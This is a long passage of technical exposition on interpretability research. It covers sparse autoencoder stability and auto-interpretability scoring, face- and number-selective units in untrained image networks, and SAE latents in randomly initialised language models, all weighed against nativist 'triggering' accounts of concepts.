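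If an SAE uncovered a fixed list of features, a second training run should produce the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. They paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other to make the overall match as close as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, the two SAEs shared only about 30% of their 131,000 latents.

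The overlap depends on the SAEs being compared. Pairs of SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. SAEs with the older ReLU design and sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier work on small ReLU dictionaries had found over 90% agreement. Among nine SAEs trained on the same Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

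The unshared latents may still be real features. If a layer has more features than an SAE has latents, two runs could each find a different part of the full set. Some unshared latents had a clear pattern, including one active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. But a latent from a single run is weak evidence of a feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that we should not read it as a complete list of what the model uses.

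### Scoring a description

An SAE's latents are unlabeled, and an SAE can have 131,000 of them, too many to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses language models to label them. For each latent, one model reads 40 short passages in which the latent is active, with the activating words marked, and writes a description. A second model uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other passages. The auto-interpretability score measures how accurate those predictions are.

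There are several ways to set up the prediction. In simulation, the original version, the second model estimates the latent's activation on every word, and the score is the correlation between its estimates and the true values. In detection, the model only decides whether a whole passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some words marked and decides whether those are the words that activate the latent. If the description is "words about going back", the model should accept "they decided to «return» home" and reject "they «decided» to return home".

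The same description can score differently on fuzzing and detection. For example, a latent might be active on the word "the" in legal documents and be described as "the word 'the'". This description does well on fuzzing because the correctly marked words are all "the" and most of the wrongly marked ones aren't. It does badly on detection because nearly every passage of English contains "the". Using both tests helps show whether a description captures the context as well as the word.

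A description of a latent can score well even if most of the passages it picks out in ordinary text don't activate the latent. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses a typical test, with 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones. Activating passages are much rarer in ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues say that fewer than 0.01% of passages activate a given latent. Suppose a description correctly picks out 90% of the activating passages and wrongly picks out 10% of the others. It would score 0.90 on the balanced test. But if 100 in a million ordinary passages activate the latent, the description would pick out 90 of those and about 100,000 others. Scores also depend on how researchers build the test, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in auto-interpretability scores to choices in the scoring pipeline.

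A latent with a low score can still be meaningful. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model produce words related to reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6 because the passages that activate it have no simple pattern, although its effect on the output does. These scores also favour latents that someone can describe briefly in words. This bias matters for the language account because, if researchers discard the other latents, the remaining features will fit human vocabulary well whatever their origin.

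### SAEs against known features and random dictionaries

SAEs reproduce activations well and get good auto-interpretability scores, and researchers have often treated this as evidence that the latents are real features. Korznikov and colleagues tested that inference in two ways. In the first, the experiment on artificial activations, they gave each SAE exactly as many latents as there were known features and set it to use about 20 at a time, the true average.

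They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 minus the SAE's squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average vector. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered less than a tenth. Almost all the recovered features were frequent ones, which makes sense because a rare feature contributes little to the total error. When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three found almost none while explaining about 67% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well whether it finds nearly all the features or almost none. The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike real ones, so we can't treat the recovery rates as estimates for a real network.

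Nobody has a list of the true features for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had a part frozen at random values. In one version they fixed the decoder, so that every latent kept a random direction. In another they fixed the encoder weights, so that a random projection and a learned threshold determined when each latent was active. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

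On a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, the frozen SAEs scored close to the trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Probing measures how well the best single latent picks out a concept, such as a profession or a positive review. A causal editing test might replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

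These results show that good scores are not enough to validate a dictionary, partly because of its size. With 73,728 latents to choose from, the best one for a given concept will often score well by luck. Klotz and colleagues found the same effect in image models, where even untrained SAEs matched human concepts better as their dictionaries grew.

But the headline figures come from different frozen versions, so the results do not show that trained SAEs learn nothing. An SAE with a fixed decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only about 0.55 on editing, while a soft-frozen SAE scored 0.66 on probing and 0.73 on editing. Across three layers in two language models, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

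"Soft-frozen" latents can also still learn a substantial amount. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to another, learned direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore point substantially towards a real feature, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that it has practically no chance of aligning closely with one. They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and their evidence supports that reading.

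All these SAEs also used activations from a trained language model. Frozen SAEs test what the dictionary adds, but measuring the effect of the model's own training requires a separate experiment with SAEs on untrained language models.

### Checks before asking about origin

A candidate feature should first beat a control that could produce the same result without the feature. For a probe, the control is a probe trained on random labels that allow the same shortcuts. For a latent, it is the best match from an untrained or frozen dictionary of the same size. The candidate should also reappear when researchers repeat the search with a new seed or use a different method. Agreement between a probe and an SAE is useful because only the probe depends on labels, so the two are less likely to make the same mistake.

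Next, the candidate should respond to the property itself, not to something that usually accompanies it. Klotz and colleagues tested this with pairs of images that differed in one respect. For example, they used an image editor to change a bird's plain belly to a striped one, then checked whether the latents matched to "striped belly" switched on and those matched to "plain belly" switched off. Latents from trained SAEs often did, whereas untrained SAEs scored close to zero. With TopK SAEs on bird images, larger dictionaries produced latents that correlated better with the human labels but responded much worse to the edits. In many of those cases, the correlation evidently came from something other than the labelled attribute.

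Researchers can also test SAE latents by removing the space they span from the model's activations and training a new SAE on what is left. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) did this in Gemma 2 2B with "dense" latents, which are active on more than 10% of words and which some researchers suspected were a by-product of SAE training. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. This shows that the SAEs were responding to something in the model's activations. It does not show that each dense latent has the right direction, since many sets of directions span the same space.

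The last check is causal intervention. Ablation removes a direction **d** of length 1 from an activation vector by subtracting the part that lies along it:

**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **d**)**d**

For the dog in the earlier table, **a** = (3, 0, 3) and the "furry" strength is 4. Ablation changes the vector to (1/3, 4/3, 1/3), which has a "furry" strength of zero. The network then continues from the altered vector. If it uses the feature, its output should change in a way that fits the feature's supposed meaning, and ablating other directions should not have the same effect.

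Sun and colleagues ablated several latents that appeared to control how certain the model is about the next word, and compared them with 50 randomly chosen latents. Ablating some of them changed the model's certainty far more than ablating the random ones did, but ablating others made almost no difference, although their directions had looked equally promising. The largest effect shrank when the researchers held fixed a later step that rescales the activations, so the model probably uses that latent's direction to adjust the scaling.

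An intervention is more convincing when researchers choose the direction beforehand. The editing test that frozen SAEs passed uses training to select which of tens of thousands of latents to swap. A large enough set of badly chosen directions can add up to the right change, so passing the test doesn't show that any one of them is a feature.

Researchers can learn little from ablating an untrained network, because it has no useful performance to damage. They therefore need to establish a feature's causal role in the trained network, then look in the untrained one for units or directions that already respond to the same property.

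## Testing image networks before training

The best evidence for the view that inputs trigger features comes from image networks with random weights. Researchers have found units in these networks that respond selectively to faces, certain flowers and particular numbers of dots.

### Face units in random networks

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, followed by three layers that sort images into classes. Baek and colleagues removed the last three and drew the weights of the other five at random from a bell curve centred on zero, with its width set so that signals would keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. Then they showed the network 200 greyscale pictures each of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. The classes had similar brightness, contrast, size and position, so a unit could not respond more to faces just because the face pictures were brighter.

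A unit counted as face-selective if its average activation was significantly higher for faces than for any other class. The last convolutional layer applies 256 sets of weights, called filters, at 13 × 13 positions, which makes 43,264 units. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units per network, or 0.58%, were face-selective.

To measure how strongly a unit prefers faces, Baek and colleagues used a face-selectivity index:

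FSI = (mean for faces − mean for non-faces) / √((σ²_faces + σ²_non-faces) / 2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the unit's activations. An index of 0 means the unit responds equally to both kinds of picture, and an index of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. The typical index in the untrained networks did not differ significantly from that of 158 face neurons in monkeys, but a second test, which compares whole distributions, found a difference.

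Face-selective units were rare in the first two layers (0.008% and 0.047%) and much more common in the next three (0.49%, 0.53% and 0.58%). The index also rose with depth. A first-layer unit computes one weighted sum over a small patch of the image, so it cannot respond to the layout of a whole face. Deeper units cover more of the image and combine the outputs of many earlier units. Baek and colleagues conclude that face selectivity needs a hierarchy of layers as well as random weights.

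The units' activations dropped when the researchers scrambled the parts of a face, or kept its texture but destroyed its layout, which suggests that the units respond to the whole face. The units also responded more strongly to faces in four sets of pictures that had not been used to select them. Changing the spread of the random weights to between 5% and 200% of its usual value made little difference to how many units passed.

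The researchers also looked for the image that would activate each unit most strongly. They showed the network 2,500 patterns of bright and dark blobs, added the patterns together, weighting each by how strongly it activated the unit, and repeated the process 100 times, each time building on the previous result. For face-selective units, the result looked roughly like a face. A second method gave similar results, but unlike the first, it used an image generator trained on photographs, which could itself have made the pictures more face-like.

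Random weights can produce such units by chance, because each deep unit responds to some arbitrary arrangement of light and dark, and with so many units, a few of these arrangements will resemble a face. Baek and colleagues argue that this is most likely for objects with a simple, consistent layout. They tested the idea on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found selective units for only 39, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Classes whose activation vectors formed tighter clusters tended to have more selective units (a correlation of 0.59).

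Faces are therefore not special in the untrained network. The same result limits how much triggering could explain, since 961 of the 1,000 classes had no selective units. It is harder for a unit to be selective for one class among 1,000 than among six, which may account for some of the gap.

Unlike selectivity for faces, selectivity for emotional content seems to depend on training. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether filters in the image network VGG-16 preferred pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures. After training on object recognition, this selectivity increased with depth. With random weights, it was low in every layer and showed no clear trend with depth. Testing an untrained network can therefore produce a negative result, which makes the positive result for faces more informative.

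### How many units would pass by chance?

The threshold was P < 0.001 on a two-sided rank-sum test, which ranks all the activations from two classes together and checks whether one class tends to rank higher. There was no correction for the number of units, so some of the 43,264 tested could have passed by chance.

If no unit distinguished faces from anything else, a single test would give a false positive for one unit in 1,000. Half of those units would have lower activations for faces, so the probability of a false face unit is 0.0005, and the expected number of false face units is 43,264 × 0.0005, or about 22.

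That figure assumes one comparison between faces and everything else, but the paper's definition is stricter, because a unit must respond more to faces than to each of the other classes separately. If we count only the four object classes, and account for all four tests using the same face activations, the expected number falls to about 0.04 per network. Including scrambled faces would lower it further. Units that share a filter are not independent, but this affects the count's variation between networks, not its average.

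The observed 250 is more than eleven times even the looser estimate, so a lucky choice of images cannot explain it. Chance differences in the weights can explain it, and this is the triggered account, in which some random weights happen to favour faces and would do so for any reasonable set of face pictures.

A unit can have a low P value and still be a poor face detector. With 200 pictures in each class, a unit can pass the test against flowers if it responds more strongly to a randomly chosen face than to a randomly chosen flower about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Many of the units may do better.

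Baek and colleagues tested whether the face-selective units could together support face detection. They trained a linear classifier on the units' activations for pictures not used to select them. With the 465 face-selective units of one network, the classifier did about as well as with all 43,264 units. A classifier could also detect faces from units that preferred other classes, such as flowers, and failed only with units that had no class preference. Units other than the face-selective ones therefore also carried information about faces, and the classifier had to learn how to use that information.

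### Training with and without faces

The doorknob problem is a reason to train a network on images without faces, and Baek and colleagues did something close to this. They trained networks on three sets of images. The first had 500 ImageNet classes with no recognisable faces. The second had all 1,000 classes, which include faces in some photographs but have no "face" label. The third added a labelled class of faces to those 1,000. Training on the first two sets lowered face selectivity, and training on the third raised it. The number of face-selective units fell with all three, from 4,267 before training to 2,452 with the first set, 3,561 with the second and 3,585 with the third.

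So the starting weights alone did not maintain the selectivity. Baek and colleagues suggest that training on faces sharpens the strongly selective units and prunes the weak ones. This fits the results of the third case, in which face detection also improved. But the added faces came from the collection that the researchers used to measure selectivity, so some of the gain may be specific to those pictures. The third case also added a face label along with the face pictures, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

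### Number units and the sample-size objection

Research on number started with a trained network. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a convolutional network to classify photographs, then showed it 336 images, each containing 1 to 30 dots or other shapes. Some images had dots of random size and spacing, some kept the dots' total area and density constant, and some had varied shapes within an outline of constant area.

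A unit counted as number-selective if its activation varied significantly with the number of items (P < 0.01) but not with the style, and if the effect of number did not depend significantly on style. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met these criteria. Each responded most to one number and less to numbers further from it, as number neurons in monkeys do. A small network that took these units as input learned to judge whether two images had the same number of dots, and was right 81% of the time.

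Units of this kind can appear without training. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues randomly rearranged the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet. This kept the trained values but destroyed their arrangement, and number-selective units still appeared. In its account of the team's 2021 follow-up paper, the South Korean university KAIST attributes such abilities to the statistical complexity of layered connections.

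The team traced the tuning to combinations of units whose activation rises with the number of dots and units whose activation falls. A small example shows how this can work. If *n* is the number of dots, let one unit compute ReLU(*n* − 10) and another ReLU(10 − *n*). A unit in the next layer that gives both a weight of −1 and adds a constant of 5 computes

ReLU(5 − ReLU(*n* − 10) − ReLU(10 − *n*))

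A unit whose activation is 5 for ten dots and falls to zero at 5 and 15 dots is tuned to ten. Random weights sometimes produce roughly this tuning by combining units whose activation rises with number and units whose activation falls. But Nasr and colleagues found few such units in their trained network, and removing them hardly changed the number-selective units. Trained and untrained networks may therefore develop similar tuning in different ways.

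Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, treated the result in untrained networks as a reason to distrust the whole method. They gave random weights to a network with the same design as Nasr and colleagues' network, and 12.8% of its units passed the test, compared with 9.6% in the trained network. They then used more images than the original experiment, which had seven for each combination of number and style. With 20, only about 2% of the trained network's units passed, and with 80, none did. The share in the untrained network also fell sharply. Zhang and Wu concluded that the number units were an artefact of too small a sample.

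Their results support the narrower conclusion that chance alone cannot account for the 9.6% or 12.8% of units that passed. A unit whose response doesn't depend on number, style or anything else about the dots has a 1% chance of passing the first condition, and about a 98% chance of then passing the other two. About 1% of units should therefore pass all three by chance, and adding images would not reduce that share.

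More images make small effects easier to detect, including effects of style, so a unit that responds strongly to number but also slightly to dot size can pass with seven images and fail with 80. The fall to zero, below the level expected by chance, suggests that nearly all the units responded at least slightly to something besides number.

Units can pass the test even with a large sample. When Zhang and Wu trained the same network design to report the number of dots, 68.4% of its units passed, and about 60% still did with 100 images per combination. The network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when the researchers made the dots vary 50% more in size. Still, training it to report number produced units whose response to number was largely independent of style, which neither random weights nor training on objects had done.

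### Number and proportion

In the preprint *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mixing matters when a network has to keep two quantities separate. They compared 20 untrained AlexNets with the same networks after training on ImageNet. Co-author Jaeson Jang also worked on the studies of face and number units in untrained networks.

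By the usual measures, training made little difference. It reduced the share of number-selective units from 7.7% to 5.7% and sharpened their tuning, raising an index of selectivity from 0.569 to 0.948. A linear classifier used a sample of these units to decide which of two images had more dots. It was right 84.5% of the time with untrained networks and 85.4% with trained ones.

The harder task used black and white dots, and the classifier had to choose the image with the higher proportion of white ones. An image with 4 white dots out of 6, for example, has a higher proportion than one with 5 out of 10, even though it has fewer white dots. The psychologists Karina Hamamouche and Sara Cordes had found that younger children perform near chance when number and proportion conflict in this way, and that older children do better.

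On conflicting pairs, the classifier scored 49.9% with untrained networks and 60.6% with trained ones. It would have scored 0% if it had used only the number of white dots, so a score near 50% suggests that the two cues influenced it about equally.

Training improved the conflict score in all 12 architectures that Cho and colleagues tested, usually by more than in AlexNet. In one vision transformer, it rose from 61.9% to 95.0%. On simple number comparison, untrained networks did not always closely match trained ones. In a version of this task that used a whole layer's activations, AlexNet scored 93.2% before training and 95.8% after, while EfficientNet-B0 scored 58.9% and 96.0%. The researchers tested only one network of most designs, including EfficientNet-B0, so individual figures are uncertain. Still, the architecture seems to strongly affect how much number information random weights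 provide.

### The angle between two quantities

To see what training had changed, Cho and colleagues measured how the last convolutional layer represented number and proportion. They averaged the activation vectors for each number of dots across all proportions, then found the direction in which these averages varied most. They did the same for proportion but kept two directions, which form a plane. Such sets of directions are called subspaces.

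The principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. If **u** and **v** are directions of length 1 in the number and proportion subspaces, then

cos θ = the largest possible value of |**u** · **v**|

In AlexNet, the angle between the two subspaces was 5.8° before training and 31.6° after. At 0° the subspaces share a direction, while at 90° a change in one quantity would not affect the reading of the other.

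The part of the number direction perpendicular to the proportion plane has length sin θ, which grew about fivefold with training, from 0.10 to 0.52. Number and proportion were more separate than before but still far from independent.

Cho and colleagues also measured overlap, because the angle does not measure how much individual images vary around the average. Overlap is the extent to which activation vectors for different combinations of number and proportion occupy the same region. It runs from 0 (fully separate) to 1 (identical), and training reduced it from 0.282 to 0.083.

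To test the effect of each measure, they edited the activations of trained networks and then retrained linear classifiers to read number and proportion from them. Increasing the overlap made the classifiers less accurate. Changing the angle hardly affected accuracy, but when the angle was wider, removing one quantity's subspace impaired the reading of the other less. The better conflict score is therefore probably due more to the reduced overlap than to the wider angle.

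Training also made number and proportion more independent in some respects but not others. In AlexNet, removing the proportion plane raised the average error in reading number by 3.2 dots before training and by 2.0 after. But removing the number direction hurt the reading of proportion slightly more after training than before.

### Separation without labels

Because ImageNet labels are words, language might have helped separate the two quantities. Cho and colleagues also trained AlexNet on other tasks, including matching two altered views of the same image and telling how far a photograph had been rotated. The last two columns give accuracy at choosing the higher proportion of white dots.

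| Training | Principal angle | Overlap | Pairs without conflict | Pairs with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8° | 0.282 | 76.9% | 49.9% |
| Photographs with correct labels | 31.6° | 0.083 | 78.9% | 60.6% |
| Photographs with shuffled labels | 1.8° | 0.565 | 54.6% | 59.3% |
| Matching views of photographs | 46.8° | 0.065 | 82.8% | 61.6% |
| Judging the rotation of photographs | 32.6° | 0.102 | 74.8% | 52.6% |
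| Matching views of computer-generated patterns | 58.3° | 0.052 | 82.9% | 59.6% |
| Matching views of random noise | 1.6° | 0.561 | 52.3% | 72.5% |

Networks trained to match views of photographs separated number and proportion more than networks trained on labels did. Computer-generated geometric patterns produced the widest angle between the two, so the separation required neither words nor photographs. This is what we would expect if training constructs the separation from regularities in images. Training on noise, which has no such regularities, or on shuffled labels, which are unrelated to them, left the quantities less separated than they were before training.

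The conflict scores show a less clear pattern. The network trained on noise scored highest, at 72.5%, but it was barely above chance on the easier pairs, and Cho and colleagues could not explain the result. The network trained with shuffled labels shows a similar pattern. A good conflict score is therefore meaningful only if the network also does well when the cues agree. Training a network to judge rotation separated the two quantities about as much as training it on labels, but barely improved the conflict score, so separation does not guarantee better performance.

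An earlier experiment also produced a representation of number without number labels. *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain* (Kondapaneni and Perona, 2021) trained a network to tell, from images of a scene before and after an action, whether someone had added an object, removed one or shaken the scene. The network came to arrange images along a line by the number of objects in them. The order held for up to 30 objects, although the training scenes had at most three. But the actions amount to adding one, subtracting one and changing nothing, so the training signal contained information about number. The photographs and patterns in the newer study came with no such signal, so that study is better evidence that number and proportion can separate as a by-product of learning something else.

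### What a defender of triggering could say

A defender of triggering could accept these results without giving up the account, because Fodor does not require an innate concept to be usable at first. The untrained AlexNet contained considerable information about proportion. From its activations, a linear classifier identified the correct one of seven proportion ranges 69% of the time, compared with 83% after the network was trained and 14% by guessing. The defender could say that the network had both quantities all along and that training only made them easier to use.

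The kind of training that worked might seem to support this argument. Labelled photographs and geometric patterns don't teach a network about the proportion of white dots, yet training on either led networks to separate that proportion from number. In a similar way, a giraffe could in principle trigger the concept DOORKNOB.

The first point has some merit, since a network can possess a feature to a greater or lesser degree. But if a network possesses every property that a classifier could learn to extract from its activations, then random networks possess many features, because they preserve much of the information in the image. This is close to the sense of possession that Carey called empty. The triggered account is more informative if it requires the starting weights to provide the feature in a form that the rest of the network can use. The untrained AlexNet did not meet that requirement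 on the conflict task.

The results for noise and shuffled labels are a problem for the argument about unrelated triggers. If training only released something already there, it is hard to see why it should need structured images and a learnable task. The face experiment is also a problem for the argument, since selectivity for faces depended on what the training images and labels contained.

A defender of the view that inputs trigger features can still point to the selectivity present before training. Networks with random weights contain more units that prefer faces or particular numbers of dots than sampling error can explain, and training might start from these units. But these studies selected units separately before and after training, so they do not show that any face unit in a trained network developed from one that existed before training.

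## Testing language models before training

Researchers have also looked for features in untrained language models, mostly by training SAEs on the activations of models with random weights. Many of the resulting latents have clear descriptions in words, and in large models these descriptions score about as well as those of latents from trained models. These results look like even stronger evidence for triggering than the face units, but most of the latents seem to respond to a single word or word fragment, which a network can tell apart from others without learning anything.

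### Five versions of each model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. The researchers compared five versions of each model.

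| Version | Embeddings | Weights in the layers | Does a token always start from the same vector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | Yes |
| Step 0 | Original random values | Original random values | Yes |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | New random values | New random values | Yes |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | New random values | Yes |
| Control | Fresh noise at every occurrence | Trained | No |

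Step 0 is the checkpoint from before training. For the re-randomised versions, the researchers replaced each table of weights with random values that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In the control, "dog" starts from an unrelated vector in each sentence.

For each version, they trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 latents for every dimension of the model's activation vectors, with 32 active at a time. They picked 100 latents at random from each SAE, had a language model describe each one, and scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test.

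In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped. The control scored close to chance, so a lenient judge alone does not explain the high scores of the randomised versions.

The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random models well. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) trained similar SAEs on the smallest Pythia model. These SAEs explained an average of 75% of the variance when the model had trained weights and 71% when it had random ones. Together, these results show that ordinary SAEs can score well on an untrained model, which adds to Korznikov and colleagues' finding that partly frozen SAEs can score well on a trained one.

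The step-0 version resembled the trained model less than the re-randomised versions did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, and the re-randomised versions match the trained model's weight size. A researcher who used only step 0 as a baseline could therefore mistake an effect of larger weights for an effect of learned features.

In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Larger models had larger SAEs, and Heap and colleagues speculate that latents in a larger dictionary are more specific and so easier to describe. They also tested smaller SAEs on the model with a billion weights, with two latents per dimension and only four active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but their auto-interpretability scores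 hardly changed, which suggests that dictionary size is not the whole explanation.

### How random weights preserve words

Some of the latents the SAEs found followed a token regardless of its meaning. In layer 20 of a re-randomised model, one latent was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". In layer 28 of another, a latent was active on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". A latent from the step-0 model was active on "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, medical training devices or running shoes.

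This is possible because a transformer keeps a running sum, so the embedding of "Stark" is still part of the vector at every later layer. Random layers also add something from the surrounding words, so the vector varies from sentence to sentence, but the part that comes from "Stark" is always the same.

Random weights also transform these vectors without mixing them up beyond recovery. Suppose that a model has two-dimensional vectors and only three tokens, and that one of its layers multiplies each vector by a random table of weights:

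W = [2 −1; 1 1]

The first output is twice the first number minus the second, and the second output is the sum of the two.

| Token | Starting vector | After W | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| lat | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| papers | (−1, −1) | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) |

Each token still has its own direction after W. Mixtures survive as well. If a vector is the sum of three feature directions with strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃, then

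W(z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + z₃**d**₃) = z₁(W**d**₁) + z₂(W**d**₂) + z₃(W**d**₃)

The directions have changed but the strengths have not, so if most strengths were zero before, most still are. An SAE trained on the output can find the new directions as easily as another SAE could find the old ones, even though nobody chose W for any purpose.

The ReLU step loses more information because it turns the vector for "papers" into zeros, leaving nothing of the token in this layer's output. This is unlikely in a wider layer. With eight random units, the chance that all eight totals are negative for a given token is 1 in 256, and real layers have hundreds or thousands of units. Even if it happened, a transformer would add the zeros to the original vector, so (−1, −1) would still reach the next layer.

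Heap and colleagues built toy models to see whether random networks only preserve sparse structure or also create it. In the first, they compressed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed the result through a small random network. The outputs still lay mostly along a few lines, with fewer points between the lines than before, so the network may have sharpened the structure.

In the second experiment, Heap and colleagues compared unstructured noise with data built from 512 artificial features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Before the data passed through a random network, SAEs could describe the structured data with much sparser activations than the noise, at the same accuracy. Afterward, the difference was small, apparently because the network had given even the noise a form that SAEs could reconstruct sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect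 matters more in language models.

Preserving the tokens is probably more important for auto-interpretability scores. A description such as "the word 'papers'" works only if the latent responds to the same word each time, and the control fails when the link between tokens and vectors is broken. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the control passes noise through trained layers, and none of the five versions combines fresh noise with random layers.

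These results could mean that the scores are misleading, or that the SAEs correctly found what was there. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the structure of the input is itself a simple computation, which an SAE might describe faithfully. On the second reading, an untrained language model has a "Stark" feature, but a high score isn't evidence that the model learned it.

### Measuring how many words a latent covers

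Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained from untrained models. It is the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Here p(v) is token v's share of the latent's total activation across the passages that activate the latent most strongly. The sum runs over all tokens with a nonzero share.

If a latent is active on only one token, that token's share is 1, and H = −1 × ln 1 = 0. If its activation is spread evenly over eight tokens, each has a share of 1/8, and

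H = −8 × (1/8) × ln(1/8) = ln 8 ≈ 2.08

Raising e to the power H converts the entropy into an effective number of tokens, which is 1 for the first latent and 8 for the second. This number also reflects how unevenly a latent's activation is spread across tokens. A latent with 93% of its activation on one token and 1% on each of seven others is active on eight tokens, but its entropy is about 0.39, so its effective number is about 1.5.

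In trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers combine different words into broader features. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Passing text through more random layers therefore did not produce latents that covered more words. In untrained image networks, by contrast, face-selective units were much more common in the later layers than in the first two.

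Entropy alone cannot identify a meaningful feature, since the control had the highest entropy and its latents were active on many tokens with nothing obvious in common. Heap and colleagues therefore plotted the entropy of individual latents against their auto-interpretability scores. In the randomised models, latents that covered more tokens tended to have worse descriptions. The trained model had some latents that responded to many different tokens and still had good descriptions of what those tokens shared. These latents are the best candidates for features that training produced.

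Low entropy does not prove that a latent is simple, either. In its three strongest examples, one latent from layer 8 of the trained model was active on "Development", preceded each time by "Economic". If the latent depends on "Economic", it represents a phrase, but its entropy is almost as low as that of a latent for "Development" alone, so counting tokens would miss the dependence on context that training had added.

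### Whether the same latents come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested how often latents reappear across many SAEs trained on GPT-2, an older language model. As in Paulo and Belrose's study, the SAEs differed only in the random seed, and a match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

In one layer of the trained GPT-2, about 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. In a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable and most were unstable. The random model's latents could still get high auto-interpretability scores, so these scores, unlike stability, did not distinguish the two models.

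This fits poorly with the idea that an untrained model contains a fixed set of token features for SAEs to find. One possible explanation is that the SAEs had 16,384 latents, while GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so they could not give every token its own latent and had to leave some out or group them. If the token vectors are random, no grouping is much better than another, and different runs would settle on different groupings of the same tokens.

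Something similar may happen on a smaller scale in the trained model. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of its unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones, so latents about spelling were less likely to reappear. But the unstable latents from different runs lay in much the same subspace, so the SAEs had captured shared structure and divided it differently.

Lan and colleagues compared trained and random models more directly. They mainly asked whether different language models organise their features in the same way. They paired latents that were active on the same tokens in two models, discarded pairs that responded to punctuation or had no strongly activating word in common, and measured how well the two sets of directions lined up after a suitable linear transformation. A score of 1 means they line up perfectly. For middle layers of two Gemma 2 models of different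 sizes, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the latents at random.

If the similarity between trained models came only from the text, a trained model should also resemble a random one. But the smallest Pythia model had very low similarity scores with a version in which everything except the embeddings was randomised, even between matching layers. Both versions started from the same token vectors, so the difference must have come from the layers or from the SAEs.

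The comparison with the random model fits the view that training reorganises the features, but there is a serious possibility that the SAEs were too weak to detect some of the similarity. Only about 1% of the pairs survived the filtering, compared with 10–30% in the main experiments. Lan and colleagues trained these SAEs on 100 million tokens, about a hundredth as many as the better ones received. Two such SAEs for the same trained model, with different random seeds, scored only 0.376 on average for matching layers.

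### Where the untrained models fall behind

Two earlier studies that Heap and colleagues discuss had found a clear advantage for trained models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared trained and random single-layer transformers and found that auto-interpretability scores separated the two. This is consistent with the Pythia results, in which the gap was widest for the smallest models. The overlap in the larger models is therefore not a general result about SAEs and random weights.

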